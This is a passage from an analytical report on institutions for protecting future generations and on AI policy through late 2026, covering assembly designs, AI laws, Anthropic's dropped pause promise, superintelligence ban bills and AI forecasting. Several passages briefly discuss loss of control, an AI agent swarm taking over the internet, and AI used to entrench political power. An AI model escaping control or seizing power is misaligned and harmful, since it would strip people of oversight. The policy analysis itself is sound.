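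The second reform is a posterity impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries require before a large construction project. Legislators who proposed a bill with significant effects beyond the next few years would have to publish an estimate of what it would do to later generations. The only penalty for a harmful bill might be embarrassment, though a stricter version would make its sponsors pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in 2019–20 would have required British public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead or explain why they had not, but it never became law. John criticises the 25-year window because a government could move the harm to year 26. He and MacAskill want assessments with no end date and no pure time preference. These would leave out a distant effect only if there were no reason to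 think the bill made it more likely.

That rule would be hard to apply to a bill that could plausibly help or harm the distant future, such as an AI licensing law. An honest assessment would have to include both possibilities, and the bill's supporters and opponents would then each quote the half that favored their side.

John and MacAskill's third reform is a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. A lottery would select a representative sample of the population to serve for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's. Members would set their own agenda and could summon experts. They would never stand for election or raise campaign money, so they would avoid two of the usual pressures towards short-term thinking. The closest precedent is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016, which led to the referendum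 that removed the constitutional ban on abortion and influenced the country's climate plan. It shows that governments sometimes act on the advice of randomly chosen citizens. But its members were discussing laws they would live under themselves, so it is weaker evidence of how people would speak for someone else.

The radical reform is a second chamber of the legislature devoted entirely to future generations. Either chamber could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. Most members would be citizens chosen by lot, and some might be experts drawn at random from several fields. An independent research institute would help the chamber set measurable long-term targets, and the chamber's only constitutional purpose would be to pursue them. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and say that it would need a culture more focused on the long term than that of any modern nation.

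### Rewards that arrive decades later

Choosing members by lot removes some bad incentives, but it does not give anyone a reason to make decisions that turn out well in the long run. John and MacAskill suggest "backwards pensioning" to provide one. The pension of a member who retired in 2040 would depend on how the chamber's decisions had turned out by, say, 2070. Officials could calculate it from the targets, or the chamber's members in 2070 could judge how well their predecessors had done. An age limit would make it likely that members lived long enough to receive the pension.

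If later members did the judging, the incentive might reach much further than one lifetime. The members of 2070 would know that those of 2100 would judge them, partly on how sensibly they had rewarded the members of 2040. A member in 2040 would then have some reason to think about 2100 too, and so on through later generations. But the incentive can weaken at each step. A millennium contains about 33 30-year periods, and if 90 percent of the incentive remained after each one, only about 3 percent would be left at the end. The chambers would also have no fixed standard. Each would have to guess what the next would approve of, and a long line of them could keep rewarding loyalty to a mistaken doctrine.

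The chamber would also have to last long enough to judge its members. If it failed at the same rate as national constitutions, about 3.6 percent a year, it would have a one in three chance of lasting thirty years. A state could still pay the pensions of an abolished chamber's members, but somebody else would have to decide what they had deserved. The Israeli commission would have been gone for a quarter of a century by the time such a judgement was due.

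John is unsure about paying for performance. He mentions evidence that public servants respond more to the work itself than to money, and his colleague Danny Bressler's objection that people need a secure income in old age. A retired member could lose part of her pension because of a war that nobody in the chamber could have prevented.

Readers of John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019), a list of 33 possible reforms, tried to extend the reward to everyone. One proposed that the state give each citizen a security that would pay out in 2119. The amount would depend on how far people surveyed that year approved of what had been done since 2019. Someone who expected to die before then could still sell the security, so its price today would reflect guesses about the survey result. Another reader asked who would owe the money. If taxpayers did, people who held the security would report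 high approval and everyone else would report low approval, whatever they really thought. A third pointed out that a person planning something harmful could sell their security beforehand.

All these schemes assume that future people can tell which decisions helped them. John accepts that without this ability their feedback would be almost random. A reader suggested a test researchers could run now: ask people in various countries how well their predecessors governed between 1919 and 2019, and compare the answers with experts' judgements. The comparison would be informative, but experts would also struggle to say what would have happened under different decisions. Even for the Welsh Act, nobody has worked out after ten years what would have happened without it.

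### Capture and present quarrels

Jess Riedel, the physicist who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, published a list of objections to John and MacAskill's paper in 2020. He argued from public choice theory, which assumes that people in politics pursue their own interests much as they do in markets. If so, interest groups have reason to capture any body that influences policy, and people not yet born cannot complain when it happens. He asked how the research institutes would keep out vested interests, and why a government should not simply pay universities to do the work. He also asked what, besides its instructions, would make a futures assembly serve future people. He expected opponents of a project to use impact assessments to block it for their own reasons, as they already do with environmental assessments. He observed that forecasts about posterity, unlike environmental ones, often cannot be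 checked within a reasonable time.

John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, so they need one trusted, nonpartisan body to summarise it, and that a body inside government would have better access and more authority. He argued that selecting members through professional associations or by lot would make capture harder, as would a large staff and frequent changes of leadership. He conceded that the futures assembly has no strong mechanism for making members care more about future people. It relies on the concern nearly everyone already has, and removes the elections, donors and parties that get in the way. He found the objection to impact assessments the hardest to answer. An independent institute could write them instead of politicians, but he remained quite uncertain how to prevent obstruction.

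To reduce obstruction, Patel would put a single agency in charge of enforcing the assessments instead of letting anyone sue. A government could then dismiss the agency's head if the rulings were unreasonable. This makes abuse easier to correct, but it also lets the government remove an official whose rulings are merely inconvenient. The Welsh committee, by contrast, wants to make the commissioner more independent of ministers.

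A deeper difficulty, which better appointments would not remove, is that almost any policy can be defended in the name of future generations. A reader of John's list imagined one politician who wants to stop all use of natural resources to preserve the Earth for future generations, and another who wants to use as much as possible so that they inherit a richer economy. This has already happened in Wales, where the government and the commissioner disagreed about whether a motorway was compatible with the Act's duty to meet future needs. The text left room for the argument they were already having, and neither side had captured the institution. Unborn people cannot say which of those claiming to speak for them is right, and nobody alive today will find out who was right about effects a thousand years away.

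### Speaking for people in 2060

Researchers can test whether the task alone can change how people decide, the question Riedel raises about the futures assembly. Future Design, a research programme associated with the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Kochi University of Technology, asks some participants to speak for people who do not yet exist.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo, 2017) describes the basic experiment, in which groups of three play one after another, like generations. Each group chooses between two sums of money and divides the one it takes among its members. The first group can take 36 or 27. If it takes the larger sum, both amounts fall by 9 for the next group, which chooses between 27 and 18. If it takes the smaller sum, the next group has the same choice. Every group can therefore gain 9 by being selfish, but four selfish groups in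 a row would receive 90 in total (36, 27, 18 and 9), while four that took the smaller sum would receive 108.

The researchers asked one member of some groups to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Sixty percent of the groups with such a member chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of those without one. This is a large effect for a single instruction, and some evidence against Riedel's suspicion that a mandate alone achieves nothing. But the later groups were real people who would soon play the same game, and everyone knew exactly how each choice would affect those groups. The sums were also small, and no industry had a reason to lobby the person who spoke for the future.

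The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real policy in 2015, when it had to prepare a plan reaching to 2060. Some groups of residents discussed the plan as themselves, while others imagined living in 2060 at their present age. The imaginary residents of 2060 tended to propose more ambitious measures and to accept more inconvenience in the present. After related discussions about the ageing water system, the town raised its water charges by 6 percent. Residents therefore pay more now for a later benefit, though many of them will share in it.

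Researchers at Kochi have also tested Demeny voting, in which some voters cast a second ballot for future people. According to a summary in the discussion of John's list, voters with only one ballot were more likely to support the policy that helped the future when the experimenters explained why others had two. Without the explanation, the extra ballots did not have this effect, and the researchers suspected that single-ballot voters found the system unfair. An earlier Japanese survey had found that parents sometimes, but not usually, vote differently when they vote for a child. An institution of this kind seems to depend heavily on whether people outside it understand and accept its purpose, and Israel's commission failed in this respect.

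### Does power get a body abolished?

Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman had the strongest powers, and neither survived in its original form. The advisory bodies in Finland and Wales still exist. John and MacAskill base their caution about powerful bodies on this contrast, but they also describe an exception, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress abolished even though it could not delay or block anything.

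| Body | Strongest power | Fate | How far ahead it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Publishing studies | Abolished | Varied by study |
| Israel's commission, 2001–2006 | Delaying a bill | Abolished | No fixed period |
| Hungary's separate ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Going to court | Reduced to a deputy | No fixed period |
| Finland's committee, since 1993 | Replying to the government's report | Still exists | Usually 10 to 20 years |
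| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | Reviewing public bodies | Still exists | Under 5 years to over a decade |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule. If chance alone had determined which three of the five bodies closed or lost their independence, the two most powerful would both have been among them 30 percent of the time.

Elections explain the closures at least as well as power does. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment after the Republicans won control in 1994 and promised to cut spending. Lapid's party, which had sponsored the Israeli commission, lost all its seats in 2006. Hungary's ombudsmen lost their separate offices after a new government won a majority large enough to write a constitution. In each case the people who had wanted the body were no longer in charge. Finland's committee has survived many changes of government, perhaps because every large party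 has members on it and none sees it as an opponent's creation. The Welsh office went through no change of governing party in its first ten years, since Labour led every Welsh government from the passing of the Act until the 2026 election.

Their powers may still have made the Israeli and Hungarian bodies more tempting targets. Tremmel (2021) argues in *The Four-Branches Model of Government* that offices for future generations should have the right to initiate laws but not to delay or prevent them. The elected parliament would then keep the final decision, and its members would have less reason to resent the office. They could also ignore it more easily, because a parliament can let a proposal lapse without debate, whereas delaying a bill forces somebody to negotiate.

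None of these bodies has worked on a timescale close to millennia. Under official guidance on the Welsh Act, public bodies should look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25, but the Senedd committee heard that some set objectives for five years or less, in some cases to fit the political cycle. Because Senedd terms are being cut from five years to four, the commissioner and the auditor general will also have to report more often. Yahaba's residents looked about 45 years ahead, to a date the younger ones could expect to see. Hungary's constitutional clause on natural resources has no end date and could in principle protect someone in the year 3000, but the cases brought under it have concerned harms such as polluted groundwater, which would first affect people alive now.

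## What time horizon has AI policy had so far?

No future-generations body has yet played a part, so ordinary legislatures, ministers and AI companies have written the rules for advanced AI. They have had to regulate a technology that can change greatly between one election and the next.

### Twelve doublings in four years

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete at least half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months. Several estimates from 2026, including those of Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), put the recent doubling time at about four months.

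At that pace, the length of tasks AI can do would double about twelve times in a four-year term, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. If AI could do tasks that take a person one hour when a parliament met, by the next election it could do tasks that take about two working years. At the older pace, it could do only tasks that take about three working weeks. The faster trend may not hold for four years, and METR considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

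European law has moved much more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

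The table shows how much the length of AI tasks would grow during these delays and during two political terms.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay for AI in products | 12 months | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| EU delay for other high-risk systems | 16 months | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| One US Congress | 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
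| A four-year term | 48 months | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

The Commission justified the delay partly by noting that the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, see the Omnibus as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition, and both explanations may be true.

A law can stay current even if it is slow to change. A ban on fraud written a century ago still covers fraud by computer, and EU lawmakers try to get the same effect with "future-proof" laws, which regulate what a technology does instead of how it works. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024 and found broad agreement that the AI Act's durability will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. But "future-proof" here means only that the law should not become obsolete, and a law could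 remain usable for fifty years without addressing any harm more than a year away.

### Knowing too little or acting too late

Governments can reply that they cannot regulate effects nobody can yet describe. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change how a technology develops while it is new, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and armies depend on the technology, which makes it hard to control.

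Suppose the right rule would prevent harm worth 100 if it came early. A government that acts at once has a 40 percent chance of choosing that rule, so acting is worth 40. If it waits five years, its chance rises to 90 percent, but the rule would then prevent only a third of the harm, so waiting is worth 30. It might do better by first spending 5 to learn more. If that raised its chance to 70 percent within two years, while the rule could still prevent 80 percent of the harm, the plan would be worth 51 after subtracting the 5.

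These numbers are invented, but they show why many people who worried about AI asked for transparency laws first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators would have evidence to use later.

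The strategy fails if the technology moves too fast. In the example, if a rule could prevent only half the harm after two years, gathering evidence first would be worth 30, less than acting at once. Amodei thinks AI policy has reached roughly this point. He worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, which at the recent pace means three doublings. (His company would have to obey stricter rules, but it might also gain if they burdened its rivals more.)

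Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei published the essay in June with a proposal for mandatory testing. An outside evaluator would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. For now, Amodei wants rules only for the dangers already emerging, along with preparations to tighten those rules quickly. He would support harsher measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

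Lock-in would make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because a rule made after it would be useless and a mistaken rule made before it might be permanent. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, but this works only while correction is still possible.

### What the rules cover

In 2025, California became the first American state to adopt a transparency law of this kind, SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, both of which Anthropic supported. At the federal level, companies have mostly made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that no court can enforce. In it, the companies accepted internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on safety.

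| Instrument | When duties start | Required review | Furthest consequence it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Omnibus | 2025 for banned uses and general-purpose models; December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems | Yes, at regular intervals | Large-scale harm to society, including loss of control over a model |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, a yearly review of its definitions | An incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
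| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yearly reports by a state office | Mass casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion |
| White House accord | September 2026, but voluntary | Outside audits of the companies | Safety failures at the companies that signed |
| US–China dialogue | No binding duties | No, but further meetings | A serious AI incident, or a major military operation launched without human involvement |

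The state laws measure a harm by its size, not by how long it lasts. They would cover an accident that injured sixty people and ended the same day, but not a change that injured nobody and that no later government could reverse. The EU's wording about harm to society is broad enough to include such a change if a regulator decides to read it that way.

Trump also signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises its aims as promoting innovation and protecting computer systems from attack and American technology from theft. The order rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Any later president can withdraw it with a signature,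 as Trump did with his predecessor's discount rates.

The dialogue with China began after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they had not specified which incidents would count. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After another summit in November, he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also insisted that American laboratories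 keep their lead. Only days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

These understandings depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office and Xi is 73. The channel does not yet bind their successors, but it may be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a direct line for written messages, in 1963, and only later signed treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals.

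### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can make rules for themselves faster than legislatures can, and they can drop them just as fast. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

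The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. It added that no developer could build some of the strongest safeguards without help from the rest of the industry, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

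This reasoning may well be correct, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The promise was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult. It lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic could release itself from it. Governments face the same commitment problem with pensions, except that a company has no opposition party or court to object when it drops a promise.

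Other developers have been willing to stop only if their rivals do. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Such offers can fail even if everyone is sincere. If five developers each think that every rival is 90 percent likely to keep an agreement, and those chances are independent, each sees only a 66 percent chance that all four rivals will comply. If they think every rival is 80 percent likely to comply, that chance falls to 41 percent. All five might prefer a joint pause and still carry on, so they would need inspections or a law that binds them all.

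### Calls to slow down or stop

In September 2026 Amodei called for a collective slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that he wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer and feared that within six to twelve months it could lead a swarm of AI agents that took over the internet. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, supported him.

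Governments responded with caution or hostility. Angela Rayner, a British minister, said she was pleased that companies were discussing threats as well as opportunities. China's Foreign Ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president. That safeguard would end with Trump's term, in January 2029 at the latest, unless voters chose another such president.

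Some legislators wanted to go further and prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban its development in Britain, and three days later more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament published a letter supporting him. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government rejected the bill. Proposals from individual MPs rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without government support.

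A ban on superintelligence also has to define it before anyone has built it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Since a regulator could hardly test for that safely, the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources developers might use to build such a system.

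In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also forbid training or modifying any system whose training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules.

Inspectors can count the operations used to train a model, but a fixed threshold soon becomes a poor measure of what the model can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match the performance of a model at the original threshold with about one eightieth of the computation. The bill would let the department's head adjust the threshold every year. Its drafters thus planned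 for AI to change quickly, though yearly adjustments would also give companies a regular opportunity to lobby.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's sponsors, asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one, and Trump could veto it. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cautions against taking the election as support for a ban. Local voters passed about 33 measures to restrict data centres, which house AI computers, but they were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure, all of which people notice within months.

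Burnham, who had refused to support a ban, took a more urgent tone on 30 November. He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

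Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold before the leaders met. The AI Security Institute, which had briefed him, was "highly uncertain" about the pace (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). American support is doubtful. Less than two weeks before Burnham's call, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

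### Neglect or indirect protection?

On one reading of this record, policymakers are ignoring the long run. Every instrument in the table would make sense even if its drafters cared nothing about anyone born after 2100, because the harms it addresses would fall on people now alive. None requires an official to estimate effects over a century. Even people who appeal to future generations usually argue from near-term dangers. When the Welsh MP Ben Lake led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the House of Commons chamber, in November 2026, he said that "we owe it to future generations" to act, but his case rested on recent hacking by AI systems and a warning of an existential threat within this decade (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

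MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that everything will turn out well as long as AI systems do what their makers want. They expect early decisions about who controls the most capable systems, what rights digital minds should have, and who may claim resources in space. Some of these decisions may come before there are trustworthy AI advisers to help with them. The new laws barely touch these subjects, although legislators have had reasons besides a short time horizon to leave most of them alone, since digital minds may not exist and claims to stars are not imminent.

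The other reading is that near-term safety rules are the best protection the distant future can get. If people lost control of AI in 2030, it would harm both people alive then and people in the year 3000, so a test that prevented it would help both. Legislators can also check within a few years whether the test works, and living voters have their own reasons to keep it. In October The Jakarta Post published an argument that AI safety is becoming a matter of national security, and that governments accept greater economic costs for security than in ordinary technology policy. If so, governments could be willing to sacrifice more to prevent a threat expected this decade than to protect distant generations.

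This second reading is persuasive for extinction and for a takeover by AI, provided that the rules constrain what companies do. So far they mostly require companies to publish information, and Europe keeps postponing its stricter duties. Disclosure is useful if legislators act on what they learn in time. Amodei's complaint that legislators are a year behind suggests they might not, though he is not a neutral judge.

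Safety tests and incident reports offer much weaker protection against lasting political control than against accidents, because such control need not begin with an accident. A government could buy reliable AI systems, put them in charge of its police and army, and gradually become impossible to remove. The systems would pass every safety test because they did exactly what their owner wanted, and developers would have no incident to report. Some experts already worry more about power than about accidents. When Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel about risks to democratic societies, 55 percent named the concentration of power, ahead of disinformation and discrimination.

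A near-term rule could also reduce this danger if it were designed to. Amodei observes that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside senior officers. The understanding between Trump and Xi is related, but it calls only for a human to be involved, so a dictator giving the order would satisfy it. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

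## Would AI make institutions more far-sighted or less?

The laws and promises described so far treat AI as something for governments to control. Governments can also use AI, and it might help them look further ahead. Better forecasts could give a minister good reason to act on a distant danger, and AI mediators could help a parliament agree in time. Rival states might use AI to check whether the others were keeping their promises. But officials who rely on such systems could lose the ability to tell good advice from bad, and governments that decide carefully could lose out to faster ones.

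### How well AI forecasts

The evidence on AI forecasting is better than the evidence on AI's other political uses, because people can score predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of AI bots and a team of professional forecasters. In spring 2026, typical questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the professionals, taken from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

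| Tournament | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

By summer 2026 the professionals' lead was so small that it could easily have been due to chance. The teams may still have differed in skill. The spring result, for example, was compatible with a true lead of almost five points for the professionals or more than two for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

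Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest open to people and bots. The AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems' scores on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its extrapolation from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that its sample is small.

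ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current prediction-market price for some questions. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore score well by staying close to what human bettors already believe, but it would have no such price to copy for questions about the year 3000.

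All these contests reward foresight over short periods. The questions in the spring tournament closed by May, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still have an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also leaves open whether AI's accuracy would extend to vaguer questions about more distant events.

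Researchers can't easily avoid the wait by testing an AI on past events, because its training data usually includes the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, warns that models cannot reliably forecast as if they didn't know an outcome. A fair test of foresight over a century would need a model trained only on texts written before the century began.

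More capable systems might not forecast much further ahead, either. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic atmosphere. If errors in political forecasts doubled every five years, an AI that cut the initial error a thousandfold could forecast only about 50 years further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. In that case, a large improvement in forecasts four months ahead might barely improve forecasts four centuries ahead. Nobody knows whether politics behaves like this, and some features of society may be far more stable than the weather.

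The more likely benefit is that good short-range forecasts become cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry could afford forecasts for fifty versions of a bill instead of one, although it could later score only those about the version that passed. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents AI forecasts and the reasons for them next to human experts' forecasts, a format officials might also use. If a government built a good public record this way, voters might have less reason to doubt its promises for the next ten or twenty years. That is conjecture, but people could test it within a decade.

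### AI in debates and negotiations

Broad participation, careful deliberation and political equality often conflict. A citizens' assembly lets a hundred people study a question closely but leaves out everyone else, while a referendum includes everyone, though few voters have time to study the question. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler and Evans, 2026) examines whether AI could ease this conflict. The paper's example is the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that drafts statements on which people with different views might agree. In a large British study, participants rated its statements above those of human mediators.

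These ratings do not show that the groups made better decisions or thought further ahead. A statement that everyone in a group likes may shift burdens onto people outside it. Tessler and Evans think that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical work.

People also have limited time for debate. If a thousand citizens each write 200 words, reading everything takes more than 13 hours at a normal pace. An AI can summarise it in minutes, but the citizens then depend on the AI's choice of what matters. *Agora* (2026) notes concerns that AI tools for large public consultations could introduce bias, misrepresent people and put too much power to interpret their words in one place. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators do not reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the debate develops. It explores AI representatives that would deliberate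 for them.

Someone will probably suggest AI representatives for future generations too. People born in 2300 cannot correct an AI that misstates their views, as living citizens can. The AI would express its designers' guesses about those people, perhaps very persuasively. It could still help, as imagining life in 2060 helped the residents of Yahaba, provided nobody mistook its statements for evidence of what future people want.

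In negotiations, AI could search for deals that people would miss. Twenty disputed issues with three possible outcomes each allow about 3.5 billion different packages, and a program could look for those that both sides prefer to no agreement. This would work only if each side told the program what it really wanted, which negotiators have good reasons to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for deal-making before any intelligence explosion. But even if AI helped governments draft a treaty within a day, they might still take a year to ratify it.

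### Checking and enforcing promises

AI could ease the commitment problem between states by making cheating easier to detect. Suppose a state that breaks a limit on AI development gains 10 if it goes undetected and loses 40 if its rivals find out. With a 10 percent chance of detection, it gains 5 on average by cheating. AI inspectors might catch more cheating by examining far more satellite images, shipping records and computer logs than human inspectors could. If they raised the chance of detection to 30 percent, the state would lose 5 on average. An AI inspector might also examine secret facilities and tell a rival only whether the state had broken the rules, though both governments would have to trust whoever had built the inspector.

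Detecting violations does not stop a later government that is willing to break the treaty openly. To bind such a government, the parties would have to give AI systems the power to enforce the treaty, as in MacAskill's proposal for a constitution enforced by AGI. Forethought's work on lock-in explains why AGI might be a more reliable enforcer than people. Human officials always have other desires, such as survival or status, whereas developers could try to design an AI with a single aim and test it in many simulated emergencies. But this assumes that someone solves the alignment problem. The 2026 talks between the United States and China had much more modest aims.

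### Delegation, control and speed

Officials might stop questioning AI advice because it is usually good. In *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, the Estonian scholar Jakobson takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of people to cows. Cows can observe people but know nothing of the financial markets and laws that determine what happens to cows. AI systems could likewise build administrative and legal structures so complex that people no longer understood how they were governed. Jakobson thinks that people can still choose how much authority to hand over, and that democracy is slow and contradictory partly because it lets them decide what they value.

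The people who control the AI systems could also gain power over everyone else. A company that advised most of a government could favour its own interests in ways that are hard to notice, and a ruler could do the same by choosing how the systems are trained. Depending on a few models would be risky even if everyone were honest. If five advisers each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If all five use the same model, the majority could be wrong 20 percent of the time. Some builders of forecasting bots already combine models from different companies so their errors are less alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

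Competition could make both problems worse. In *AI開始做政治決策，人類還能治理國家嗎？*, a Chinese-language extract from their book about AI, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie argue that if AI produced better results than human government, limiting it would seem irrational, above all to a state with rivals. They expect people to give AI more freedom as it performs better, even though people would then be unable to correct decisions they could not explain. They also ask whether an AI would stop a leader who worked closely with it from illegally extending his term.

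### From short-sightedness to disempowerment

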